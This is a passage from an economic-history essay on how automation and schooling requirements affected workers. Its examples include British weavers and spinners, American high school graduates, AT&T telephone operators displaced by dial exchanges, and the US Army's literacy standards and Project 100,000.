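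Crafts repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output and found a smaller gap:

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real earnings (1770 = 100) | Labour's share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 59.0% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 60.7% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 59.2% |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 65.3% |

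Allen puts labour's share at 49% in 1840, ten points lower. Labour's share is the average wage divided by output per worker, with both measured in the same prices. Allen had to adjust wages by the cost of living, which includes a lot of food, whereas Crafts adjusted them by the price of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth that was getting much cheaper. Crafts's method is better for working out who received the national income. The cost of living is the right adjustment for working out what a family could buy, and with it even Crafts's table shows workers falling behind from 1800 to 1840 and nearly catching up by 1850. Other historians' wage series show larger gains. Gregory Clark's rises by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, though neither Allen nor Crafts thinks it better than the series they use.

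Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, attribute most of the wage stagnation to population growth. They estimate that before 1760 English wages would fall if the population grew by more than 0.4% a year, and that industrialisation raised this limit to 1.5%. By the end of the Napoleonic Wars the population was growing at up to 1.5% a year. Their model predicts that without the changes in marriage and disease that caused the population surge, wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840, nearly doubling, instead of the actual 0.15%. They warn that the model ignores any effect of population on invention.

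Population growth may explain why the average wage rose so little, but not why weavers did so much worse than other workers. The real earnings of building labourers in Lancashire rose steadily during the same population surge. A weaver and a building labourer earned about the same around 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourer earned three to four times as much. Crafts, who doubts that workers as a whole lost out to machines, still calls the effect on some of them "devastating".

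### Who found other work

Even a modern unemployment rate would have missed much of the damage, because a woman who had lost her spinning work from November to March might have counted as a housewife, and a weaver earning 75 pence a week would have counted as employed.

Boys who started work after the power loom arrived had better prospects than the weavers. The lower middle class, which included many of the new occupations, grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Such a change can be mild. A study of English bootmaking between 1851 and 1911, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), found that machines eliminated 152,000 craft jobs while 144,000 new ones appeared. The trade shrank mainly because fewer young men entered it, so few working bootmakers lost their jobs.

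Girls had a harder time, at least outside the factory districts. Schneider thinks the end of hand spinning is an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. If he is right, the economy took nearly two centuries to absorb later generations of women after the loss of spinning work in the 1790s.

Sex, age and distance, not schooling, kept people out of the mills. These cases therefore cannot show what happens to people who lack a skill that employers start to demand, but they do show that an economy can leave large groups without adequate work for decades even without a schooling barrier. Reading lessons might have helped a weaver's son become a clerk, but they could not have raised the price of hand-woven cloth.

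Schneider considers hand spinning an unusual case because it employed one person in twelve and because machines raised output per worker a hundredfold in 70 years.

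## The high school diploma and the telephone operators, 1900–1940

American offices in the early twentieth century required schooling, which English cotton mills had never done. Clerks generally needed a high school diploma at a time when few Americans had one. Within thirty years about half of young people were earning one, and this growth in high school education is the closest parallel to the spread of reading. In the same decades the telephone company replaced most of its local operators with machines, and economists have traced thousands of the women who had worked as operators from one census to the next.

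In 1910, 18% of Americans of secondary school age attended high school and 9% of young people graduated. By 1940, 71% attended and 51% graduated, according to Goldin and Katz's *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (2011). During what Americans call the high school movement, enrolment rose much faster than literacy had in Victorian England.

New England, the Pacific coast and the prairie states led the rise in high school graduation, and the South followed later. Goldin (1998), in *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation*, drew this from school and state reports because the 1940 census, the first to ask Americans about their education, is unreliable on graduation. About 31% of native-born men born in 1910 told census takers that they had completed twelve years of school, but only about 23% could have graduated. Goldin suspects that older people overstated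 their schooling to match what had become normal for the young.

The high school also changed its purpose. Most nineteenth-century high schools prepared a few pupils for college and taught them a good deal of Latin. From around 1900 they began to teach subjects that pupils could use without going to college. Employers of office and sales staff valued accounting, typing, shorthand and algebra, and most graduates of the 1910s and 1920s took white-collar jobs. Starting in the late 1910s, chemical firms and some other technically advanced manufacturers wanted skilled manual workers who had taken geometry, chemistry, mechanical drawing and electrical shop, but most factories did not.

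### Why Americans stayed in school

Scott Alexander asked whether automation had caused compulsory schooling, but compulsion contributed little to the growth of American high schools. In an earlier version of their study of state laws, Goldin and Katz (2003) compared states that changed their rules at different times and found that compulsory schooling and child labour laws explain at most 5% of the rise in high school enrolment between 1910 and 1939. Most of these laws let teenagers leave school if they had a work permit and an eighth-grade education.

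Local districts mostly funded and ran the schools. The country had around 130,000 school districts in 1925, and the states and the federal government together paid barely 16% of the cost of schools. Goldin describes a grass-roots movement of parents, employers and young people. She thinks that "free tuition" laws, which made a district without a high school pay for its children to attend one elsewhere, may have done more than compulsory schooling laws. Nebraska passed such a law in 1907 and Iowa in 1913.

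Industry's demand for educated workers does not by itself explain where high school attendance was highest. In an earlier study, Goldin found the highest attendance in places that relied least on manufacturing and had high farm incomes. Attendance was low where industries that hired teenagers dominated, presumably because a fifteen-year-old in a mill town could earn a wage. Farm states with little manufacturing later sent educated workers to other states, so parents there were often paying to educate other states' future clerks. The Depression also raised enrolment significantly.

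Families had an economic reason to want a diploma. Iowa asked its residents about schooling and earnings in 1915, and Goldin and Katz used the answers in *Education and Income in the Early Twentieth Century* to estimate that each extra year of high school or college raised a man's earnings by about 11%. Part of the gain came from getting into white-collar work, but better-schooled men also earned more within the same occupation, even in farming.

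Britain had offices, telephones and a chemical industry without mass secondary schooling, which suggests that modern industry did not require it. In 1962, only 15% of British seventeen-year-olds were in school, while the American graduation rate was almost 70%. Less schooling may have lowered productivity or led British employers to provide more training at work, but they filled the jobs.

### The race between education and technology

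Economists call the gap in pay between more and less schooled workers the skill premium. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, explain changes in the premium by comparing the growth in employers' demand for schooled workers with the rate at which schools supply them.

Their model starts from an equation for what the economy can produce with two kinds of worker, S with more schooling and U with less:

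output = A × [λS^ρ + (1 − λ)U^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is general productivity, λ measures how much technology favours schooled workers, and ρ measures how easily one kind of worker can replace the other. If each worker earns what one more such worker would add to output, the ratio of the two wages is λ/(1 − λ) multiplied by (S/U)^(ρ − 1). Economists usually replace ρ with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Taking logarithms then gives:

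log skill premium = (1/σ) × (log relative demand − log relative supply)

Relative supply is S/U. Log relative demand is σ × log[λ/(1 − λ)], so it rises when technology favours schooled workers. When σ is large, employers can easily replace one kind of worker with the other, and a surplus of graduates lowers their relative pay only a little.

Suppose σ is 1.6, the supply of graduates relative to other workers grows by 3% a year, and relative demand for them grows by 2%. The premium changes by (2 − 3)/1.6, or about −0.6% a year. If graduates initially earn $1.50 for every dollar non-graduates earn, they earn about $1.28 after 25 years. With supply growing at 2% and demand at 3%, they would earn about $1.75. Technology favours graduates more every year in both cases, so a falling premium does not show that employers have lost interest in schooling.

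Goldin and Katz estimated σ at 1.64 by relating the pay gap between college and high school graduates to their relative numbers between 1914 and 2005. They then used that value for high school graduates and white-collar work before 1930:

| Period | Growth in relative supply of high school graduates | Change in white-collar premium | Implied growth in relative demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1910 | 1.6% a year | none | 1.6% a year |
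| 1910–1930 | 4.5% a year | −1.3% a year | 2.4% a year |

The supply of high school graduates therefore followed demand at first and then outgrew it. Clerks earned far more than manual workers before most towns had a high school, and Goldin concludes that this premium helped start the high school movement. After 1910 employers' demand for graduates grew faster than before, but supply grew almost twice as fast as demand. If supply had kept to its earlier pace, the same equation implies that the premium would have risen about 10% by 1930 instead of falling 23%.

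The last column of the table is less certain than the others because Goldin and Katz infer demand from supply, the premium and σ rather than observing it directly. Since the premium fell, supply grew faster than demand whatever the value of σ. But their finding that demand grew faster after 1910 than before holds only if σ was below about 2.3. Their own estimate for high school graduates and dropouts before 1950 is about 2, which is close to that limit, and only four of the 47 years in their data are earlier than 1963.

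In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) judge that the framework explains twentieth-century pay very well and helps explain the widening pay gaps of the nineteenth century. They had to add to it to account for some recent changes.

### What happened to clerks' pay

Goldin and Katz (1995) found in *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups* that ordinary office workers earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890 but only about one and a half times as much by the late 1920s. The title comes from Paul Douglas, an economist of the time, who thought that clerks in the 1890s had faced almost no competition because so few people had the schooling to do their work. He thought the pay gap narrowed because more workers were educated, fewer immigrants were holding down manual wages, and office machines had made clerical work easier.

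Machines cannot be the main reason, because pay also fell in occupations that machines barely touched. These are the changes in pay relative to less-schooled work between 1910 and 1930, calculated from the figures that Goldin and Katz combined into their white-collar premium:

| Occupation | Change in pay premium, 1910–1930 |
|---|---|
| Male clerks | −32% |
| Female clerks | −20% |
| Associate professors | −22% |
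| Starting engineers | −13% |

Male clerks lost the most, so office machines may have contributed. In the 1995 paper, Goldin and Katz argued that they did, by letting employers replace exceptionally able people with ordinary graduates and equipment. With an adding machine, for example, a firm could hire a bookkeeper who was not unusually quick at sums. This was an unusual kind of deskilling, because the work needed less talent but still required a diploma.

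Immigration mattered even less. Foreign-born workers fell from about 22% of the labour force in 1910 to 16% in 1930, and they were a third as likely as native-born workers to have finished high school. Goldin and Katz calculated that if the immigrant share had stayed at 22%, the relative supply of graduates would still have grown about 95% as much as it did.

A diploma remained a good investment. In Iowa in 1915, a man who had finished high school and worked all year outside farming earned about 45% more than one who had stopped after eighth grade. In 1940 the difference was about 32%.

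Goldin concludes that the falling wage premium for high school graduates led employers in certain blue-collar trades to replace less-schooled workers, often immigrants, with native-born graduates. The entry requirement in these trades rose partly because graduates had become plentiful. The work may also have changed, since the premium stopped falling in the 1930s as manufacturers wanted more graduates. Some employers may have valued the diploma for its status, as sociologists later argued.

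### Workers without a diploma

Most jobs did not require a diploma even at the end of this period. Based on school records, high school graduates made up an estimated 5.4% of the labour force in 1910 and 12.3% in 1930. A second estimate, based on census responses, is 21.2% for 1930, which is probably too high for the reason Goldin gives. By either estimate, at least about four in five workers had not finished high school. Workers without a diploma still earned 58% of all labour income in 1940.

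Like literacy, the diploma spread mainly as younger cohorts replaced older ones. A forty-year-old farmhand or machinist with an eighth-grade education could expect to find the same kind of work for years. His pay rose relative to a clerk's, a better outcome than the literacy analogy implies, but he was shut out of most office work.

These figures don't show whether people without diplomas had trouble finding jobs. The race model rules out unemployment by assumption, since it fixes the number of workers of each kind in the short run and wages adjust until employers hire all of them. National unemployment figures are not much help either, because unemployment in the 1930s was very high for reasons that had little to do with schooling. Goldin and Katz also don't follow the immigrant factory hands whose jobs went to graduates.

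### Mechanising the telephone exchange

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was the largest employer in the country by the early 1920s, and about half of its workers were telephone operators. Nearly all the operators were young, white, American-born women. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14% of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, so many held the job only briefly.

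An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Each new subscriber gave everyone else one more person to call, so the operators' work grew faster than the number of subscribers. In large cities the switchboards became bottlenecks. Engineers had built automatic exchanges in the 1890s, in which each turn of a dial on the caller's telephone moved a switch, but AT&T found manual service cheaper and better until about 1917. By 1930, 32% of its telephones had dials, and by 1940, 60% did. The last manual exchanges remained in use until 1978.

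Each exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the cutover itself took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated cutovers from company records and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They concentrated on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed over.

The dates varied partly by accident, because managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared changes in employment in cities like Lawrence with changes over the same years in cities like Lowell. This comparison removes any trend common to both, such as the growth of office work. Size was the main predictor of early conversion, so they also allowed cities of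 different sizes to follow different trends.

After a cutover to mechanical switching, the number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. Nearly 2% of the jobs held locally by young, white, American-born women disappeared at once. The effect on the whole occupation was smaller because the telephone network was growing. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. But white American-born women under 26 made up 69% of operators in 1920 and only 28% in 1940. The machines took over the easiest calls, and the remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which needed more experience.

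### Young women who came later

Young women who reached working age after their city replaced its telephone operators with dial service were about as likely to have a job as those in cities that had not. The estimated change in their employment rate was 0.03 percentage points, on a rate of about 40%. They were no more likely to be in school or married.

That estimate has a wide margin of error. Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women in this group, working or not. The 95% confidence interval for the change in employment runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.9 percentage points, so it does not quite rule out that none of those jobs was replaced. But Feigenbaum and Gross found similar results in larger cities, among women aged 26 to 35, and when they allowed for each city's expected job growth. Full or nearly full replacement is the most likely interpretation.

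The mix of jobs changed, and it changed differently for the youngest women. The table gives the change in each occupation's share of employed women, in percentage points, and the change in the typical pay of the occupations they worked in:

| Age | Telephone operators | Typists, stenographers and secretaries | Restaurant workers | Typical pay of occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −1.88 | +0.49 | +1.20 | −1.9% |
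| 21–25 | −1.16 | +0.55 | +0.44 | −0.2% |

Shares of employment always add up to 100%, so these figures show which jobs young women took but not whether there were enough jobs. Women in their early twenties more often found office work that paid about the same as the switchboard, while teenagers more often worked as waitresses for less pay. The typical pay figure is the 1940 median for women in each occupation, not what these women earned.

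The census first recorded wages in 1940, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's earnings in cities that had converted. They could not have detected a change smaller than about 10% with their data, so a modest loss is possible.

Telephone charges usually went up after a cutover to dialling, so customers were not left with more money to spend on other things, which is how economists often expect automation to create jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The telephone companies did not hire these women for other work either.

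James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross favour the explanation of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that employers invent new uses for workers when automation makes them easier to hire. Most of the extra typing and secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor who had once competed with the telephone company for staff might now hire a medical stenographer, a job title that first appeared in this period. The evidence is indirect because census takers recorded people's occupations, not their tasks. The pattern also did not appear for waitresses.

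### The operators who lost their jobs

To find out what happened to the operators themselves, Feigenbaum and Gross had to identify the same woman in two censuses ten years apart. Historians usually match people by name, birthplace and year of birth, which fails for most women because they changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross use an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which Daisy Fay of Kentucky in the 1920 census would be Daisy Buchanan in 1930.

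They relied instead on FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages. Of the operators in the 1920 census, about 35% had a page, and about half of those pages also linked to the 1930 census. This gave them 16,253 operators to follow from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. Women without descendants are probably less likely to appear on the site, so they gave extra weight to the kinds of women it under-represents.

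They compared each operator with working women of about the same age, race, marital status and birthplace from the same neighbourhood. The comparison separates the effect of a cutover from whatever else was happening to working women in that city. The table shows how a cutover changed an operator's situation at the next census, in percentage points:

| Outcome at the next census | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
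|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8 | −5 | −8 | −12 |
| Working at all | −4 | −3 | −3 | −8 |
| In a lower-paid occupation, if working | +10 | +6 | +19 | +6 |

The employment losses for the two younger groups are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, as is the figure for lower-paid work among the oldest. Women over 25 clearly lost work, and more than half of those the cutover removed from the switchboard had no job at the next census. Few moved to other telephone industry jobs or to private switchboards in hotels and hospitals. Operators over 20 were also somewhat more likely to have left their city.

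These averages probably understate the harm to women who were working at the switchboard when their city converted. If a city converted in 1929, most of its 1920 operators had already left and were not harmed by the cutover. With 40% of operators leaving each year, a company that hired only temporary replacements for two years before a cutover could have shed 64% of its permanent staff without dismissing anybody. The permanent staff who remained would mostly have been career operators.

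A survey published in 1933 by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor gives some idea of what happened to displaced operators in the first year. Of 78 operators in two cities, 18 had gone back to the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, most often in shops and offices, and 27, about a third, had done neither. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find jobs for the women.

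### What schooling the new jobs needed

Operators were already fairly well schooled for their time. The Women's Bureau reported in 1946 that telephone companies expected applicants to be high school graduates with legible handwriting, quick arithmetic and a pleasing voice. Feigenbaum and Gross think most of these requirements applied from 1910 on. Companies are unlikely to have insisted on the diploma in 1910, when fewer than one in ten young people graduated and many operators were still in their teens.

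Typing and secretarial jobs required about as much schooling as operating a switchboard, plus typing and often shorthand, which high schools taught. Feigenbaum and Gross class restaurant work as lower-skilled. They don't measure the schooling of the women who took either kind of job, because census takers did not ask about it before 1940. But neither of these main alternatives to operating seems to have required more schooling than AT&T did.

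The operators' case therefore does not show what happens when new work requires more schooling than the old, but it does show that schooling offered limited protection. A woman of 35 who had met AT&T's requirements had as much general education as most typists, but she had spent her working life learning to operate a switchboard. Unlike her, a girl still at school when dial telephones arrived could take a typing course before starting work.

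### How far the operators stand for other workers

Feigenbaum and Gross found that employment rates had not been rising faster in the converted cities before AT&T automated. This makes it less likely that the company chose cities where jobs were plentiful, which would make the adjustment look easier than it was. The cities could still have differed in unmeasured ways, but the company's records suggest that it automated because of the size of the network, not local wages.

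The Depression is a more serious problem, since it covers most of the second decade they studied. It hit cities with and without dials, so comparing the two groups removes its shared effect. But when they divided the cities by how badly the slump had hurt them, the result for later entrants changed. In the hardest-hit cities, young women's employment fell after a cutover, and the worse the slump, the larger the fall. Automation did fairly little harm to newcomers where the local economy was healthy. Cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well.

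Some employers had marriage bars, rules against hiring married women or keeping women who married. These may have kept displaced married operators out of office work, in which case some of the harm came from the rules rather than the machines. AT&T preferred single women but rarely enforced this, and 23% of telephone company operators were married in 1930. Many women also left paid work when they married, whether or not their exchange had converted, and only 41% of the operators and comparison women were working ten years later. A man supporting a family could less easily leave the labour force, so he might have been more likely to take a worse job than to be counted as out of work.

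The women who adjusted so well were also a favoured group. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and fewer offices may have been open to Black women. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs that would-be operators had pushed other workers out of typing and restaurant jobs and found none.

The labor market can also absorb workers displaced from one occupation more easily than those displaced from several at once. Operators were about 2% of employed women in 1920, and similar work was expanding quickly. Among women working outside farming, the share in white-collar jobs rose from around 20% in 1900 to nearly 50% by 1950. Typing and secretarial work absorbed many of the young women, and no machine in the 1920s could do the whole of either job.

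## The US Army's literacy standard of 1941 and its relaxation

In 1941 the US Army began refusing men who could not read at about the level of a child finishing fourth grade (age nine or ten). This is the kind of requirement the literacy analogy describes, but few American employers had ever set one so literal. Two years later the Army dropped the requirement and taught recruits to read instead.

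### Why the Army refused men who could not read

Officials justified the rule by pointing to mechanised warfare. Baukhage explained in the newspaper column *Briefs* that the Army had tried to teach illiterate draftees to operate modern military machines before the draft authorities required a fourth-grade education or its equivalent. Virginia Living's *Not Up To Snuff?* quotes a newspaper of the time that called the conflict a "machine war" in which men below that level "would be of little use".

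In the 1940 census, about 10 million of the 75 million Americans aged 25 or over had completed no more than four years of school. Draftees were younger, but over the whole war the military refused an estimated 750,000 men who failed its literacy tests. The estimate comes from Empire ADC's *Soldiers Literacy Training Collection, 1941-1945*, an archive's guide to a set of Army textbooks. Black Americans had far lower literacy rates than white Americans, so the tests excluded them disproportionately. Eli Ginzberg and Douglas Bray studied the refused men in *The Uneducated* (1953) and compared each state's rejection rate with its school spending, income per head and rural population share.

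The rule displaced nobody, because it applied only to men about to join. Some of the men it kept out also had trouble finding civilian work. In October 1942, The New Republic's *Illiteracy and the Manpower Crisis* discussed the US Employment Service's difficulty in placing people who could not read. Unemployment fell to just over 1% by 1944, so most of the refused men probably found some kind of job.

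### From refusal to a quota to no requirement

The Army grew from roughly 190,000 soldiers in 1939 to over eight million by 1945, and draft boards fell behind their quotas while it turned away men who could not read. Empire ADC gives this sequence of rules:

| Period | Rule for men who could not read |
|---|---|
| Before the attack on Pearl Harbor | Refuse all of them |
| Early 1942 | Accept them as up to 10% of inductees, if "intelligent and trainable" |
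| Winter 1943 | Accept them as up to 5% of inductees |
| A few months later | No literacy requirement |

The Army halved the quota in the winter of 1943, while it still needed men, because soldiers who could not read were causing problems in the field. It then abandoned the literacy requirement because it was short of men overseas and because rejecting so many Black recruits was hurting the government politically at home. The sequence of events does not show how much each reason contributed.

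The Army could drop the literacy requirement because it had found a way to teach recruits to read after induction. Camps had experimented with remedial classes in 1941 and 1942, and the National Museum of the Pacific War's *Behind the Lines* dates the adoption of Special Training Units as a standard part of the system to 1943. One of these units, for Black recruits, opened at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on 1 June 1943.

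### How the Special Training Units taught reading

Earlier adult literacy courses had relied on children's schoolbooks or on evening classes. In the Special Training Units, men studied in small classes during duty hours. *Mental Rejects* (Bialek, 1964), a review for a research office under contract to the Army, describes the methods. Instructors taught separate classes for men with low scores on non-verbal tests and for men who spoke little English. The instructors first held classes meant to interest the men in reading, then used words the men already knew from speech. The readers and comic books were about army life.

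Otis Mattox, a high school teacher from Nebraska who taught in one of the battalions, said the aim was to bring men to a third- to fifth-grade level, enough to do simple arithmetic and read plainly written orders. The Army also rewrote some of its field manuals in easier language. According to his account in Nebraska Studies' *Raw Recruits*, the Army soon decided that fit men like him were wasted as instructors and sent him back to the infantry.

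More than 300,000 men went through the Army's programme. Empire ADC reports that nearly 95% of illiterate recruits reached minimum literacy within two months. M. A. Seidenfeld, who worked on the programme, estimated after its first year that about 85% of the men could be made available for assignment. This figure is lower partly because it measures apparent readiness for a military job rather than literacy.

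The Army never checked how these men later performed. Bialek therefore thought it was still an open question in 1964 whether the graduates did their jobs as well as other soldiers, and whether the Army could have used them without the lessons.

The Navy ran a similar 13-week course. In 1953 the psychologists Thorndike and Hagen compared about 1,000 of its graduates with about 1,000 men who had joined at the same time from the same areas, and with another 1,000 marginal sailors. The graduates had somewhat worse records for promotion, proficiency and courts-martial, but the differences were not statistically significant. Thorndike and Hagen concluded that most of the graduates had been quite useful to the Navy. Some of the promotion gap came from entry rules at the technical schools that led to faster advancement.

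Better-controlled studies in the 1950s found no benefit from the lessons themselves. At Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, the equivalent of three full-time weeks of reading, writing and arithmetic did not noticeably raise soldiers' scores on tests of military proficiency. The Air Force doubled basic training from six weeks to twelve for one group of weak readers and added 90 hours of language and arithmetic. Eight months later they were no better off than similar men who had taken the ordinary course.

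The wartime teaching may have worked despite these results, because the two groups of men may have differed. Bialek suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that many wartime recruits had had little schooling, while those who could not read in the 1950s and 1960s had often had years of it. Two months of lessons may teach a man to read if he has never had a teacher, but are unlikely to if he still could not read after nine years of school. Men who had been to school but could not read were still joining the Army after schooling had spread. New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Army's Battle With Illiteracy* reported that between March 1954 and September 1955 the Army had to give elementary lessons to 17,118 men below fourth-grade level, about 3% of those who joined.

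### Project 100,000

In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set out to admit 100,000 men a year who would previously have failed the entrance tests, and presented this as a way to fight poverty. Congress had already refused to fund an earlier version with remedial schooling, but he could lower the standards without its approval. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026), a review of the research, reports that the services took in 341,127 men on these terms between October 1966 and the end of 1971. About 9% came in under relaxed medical rules. Of the rest, 94% had scored between the 10th and the 20th percentile on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, a general aptitude test.

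The Pentagon tracked the recruits, whom it called New Standards men, against a control group admitted under the old rules. Early figures in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) show that 40% of the New Standards men were not white, versus 9% of the control group, and that 47% came from the South, versus 28%. The New Standards men had completed 10.6 grades on average but read at a sixth-grade level. Among the Black recruits, 60% had graduated from high school. Many of these men had a diploma but lacked the skill it was supposed to certify.

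The first two rows of the table come from the Pentagon's report and the rest from Warne:

| Outcome | New Standards men | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Read below fourth-grade level | 14.4% | 1.1% |
| High school graduates | 43.3% | 75.8% |
| Passed basic training, 1966–69 | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Passed job training, among those who finished basic | 90% | 96% |
| Court-martialled within two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
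| Rank of E-4 or higher after 19–24 months | 66.7% | 81.6% |

The men did reasonably well partly because the services gave them easier jobs. In the Army, about a third went to combat units, and many of the others became cooks, supply clerks and mechanics. The Navy put 30 of them through a harder program of three successive courses in aircraft repair, with extra help. A third had to repeat the first course, more than 85% had to repeat each of the other two, and six failed the last one. The usual failure rate was 1.2%. But on practical tasks such as metalworking, they were not significantly worse than ordinary trainees.

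An Army study compared low- and high-scoring tank crewmen, repairmen, supply specialists and cooks with different amounts of experience. Supervisors rated most men at every level of ability satisfactory, but low scorers did worse on objective tests of the work. That gap closed after five years or more among crewmen and cooks but never closed among repairmen and supply specialists.

Researchers followed up the veterans twice, with contradictory results. In 1974, at about age 24, 82% of veterans from the lowest score group had a full-time job, the same share as among similar men who had never served. The veterans earned 7.5% more than those men if they had finished high school and 12.8% more if they had not. In 1986–87, 16% of Project 100,000 veterans were unemployed, compared with 3% of non-veterans, and the veterans in full-time work earned 28% less per hour. Neither study shows what military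 service did to the men, because they were not assigned to the project at random. Half of the veterans in the later survey thought it had helped them, and 14% thought it had harmed them.

Critics at the time called the project a way of sending poor and Black men to die in Vietnam, and Congressman Adam Clayton Powell called it genocide. The evidence on deaths is poor. Hamilton Gregory, who wrote a book about the project, cites an unnamed insider's total of 5,478 deaths, which would be 1.6% of the men. In one sample of Marines, 4.8% of Project 100,000 men had died, compared with 4.2% of a random sample of others, a difference that could be due to chance. Warne thinks most of the project's men never went to Vietnam. In *The Making of a Militarized War on Poverty*, Cunning (2026) criticises the Johnson administration for using military service to rehabilitate men it associated with crime, and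 argues that race shaped the programme.

### Whether the standard measured what soldiers needed

The test scores did predict performance, since low scorers failed more often, learned more slowly and won fewer promotions. But the results show that most men below the cut-off could do the work, although a cut-off implies that they could not.

By Warne's pass rates, 946 of 1,000 New Standards men passed basic training, and about 851 also passed their first course of job training. Of 1,000 ordinary recruits, 936 passed both. To get 1,000 trained men, the services therefore had to enlist about 1,175 under the lower standard or 1,068 under the old one, a difference of roughly 10%. This slightly overstates the difference, because men who failed a job course usually moved to another. For every 1,000 New Standards men, the old standard would have prevented 149 failures but excluded 851 usable men.

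The 1941 rule probably had a similar effect, although nobody tested this by training illiterate men without first teaching them to read. Illiterate soldiers caused trouble in 1942, and the Army had to simplify its manuals before it could use these men.

The armed forces could easily absorb low scorers only while there were few of them. During Project 100,000, the average IQ of new Army soldiers fell by about a point. Between 1976 and 1980, an error in scoring a new aptitude test let in 423,590 low scorers, more than Project 100,000 had, both in number and as a share of the forces. Warne reports that performance then noticeably deteriorated. The services had been putting Project 100,000 recruits in undemanding jobs to free abler recruits for harder work, but a workforce has a limited number of such jobs.

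### Whether labour shortages lower the standard

The services repeatedly lowered their standards when they needed men. The minimum test score was at times as low as the 6th percentile during the Second World War, and it was the 10th during the Korean War. A shortage can have the same effect in a volunteer army. The US Army missed its recruiting goals by about 15,000 in 2022 and 11,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army passes active duty recruiting goal after 16,000 go through extra training*. In 2022 it opened a preparatory course that gives recruits who fall short of the academic or physical standard up to 90 days to reach it. A general in charge of training told Air Force Times, in *The Army has graduated 25,000 soldiers through pre-basic prep course* (2024), that the standards "have not been lowered". In effect, the Army moved the test from before hiring to after it,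 as it had in 1943. Recruits from the academic course still dropped out of basic training more often than those who took no course, at 15.3% compared with 11.3%, according to *The Army Is Losing Nearly One-Quarter of Soldiers* (2025).

Project 100,000 is weaker evidence that shortages lower standards, because McNamara did not start it to fill the ranks. He said in 1985 that the military had not been short of people, and in 1967 his department had to impose quotas on reluctant services. The government could also have found more men by ending draft deferments for college students.

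As the war wound down, the military's need for men fell by 75% between 1968 and 1972, and officers who could choose whom to discharge often started with the lowest scorers. The failure rate of New Standards men in basic training rose from 5.4% before July 1969 to 12.4% in the following year, while the comparison group's rose from 2.5% to 4.4%. The services had also never lowered their standards for re-enlistment. Only 32% of the Army's New Standards men were eligible to sign up again, although most had done the job satisfactorily. Later studies of job advertisements found that employers also raise their requirements when applicants are plentiful.

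A wartime army can lower a requirement more easily than an employer can. It can compel men to join, and it kept the New Standards men for 18 to 24 months, long enough to get some benefit from training them. A firm that teaches its workers to read may lose them to a competitor the next month. The Army also controlled where its recruits lived, what they did all day and which job they took, which Bialek considered an advantage over civilian schools. Some draftees failed the entrance test on purpose, which applicants for ordinary jobs have no reason to do. Some Navy and Air Force recruiters also reportedly coached bright men to score badly, so that they could fill their quotas of low scorers without taking genuine ones.

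## The American dispute over automation and less-schooled workers, 1957–1979

American unemployment was 2.9% in 1953, and over the next decade it settled at a higher level in each recovery. It was 4.3% in 1957, a good year, and 5.6% in mid-1963, more than two years after the last recession ended. Some economists thought that new technology had raised the skills jobs required beyond those of poorly schooled people. Others thought that consumers, firms and the government were buying too little. If the second group was right, stronger demand would lead civilian employers to hire people they had been turning away, as the Army had done in 1943.

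Many people expected things to get worse. Time reported that the President's first annual manpower report, published in 1963, included a warning of 7% unemployment by 1967. About 7.5 million of the 26 million young people due to start work in the 1960s would not have finished high school. Commentary's *Automation and the State* broke down the 4.3 million jobs added outside farming between 1957 and 1963. Government jobs made up 46%, jobs paid for by government purchases 19%, jobs at non-profit institutions 16% and part-time jobs in private business 14%, leaving about 5% for full-time private jobs. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Johnson a memorandum written from "a feeling of foreboding about the nation's future".

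### The labour market twist

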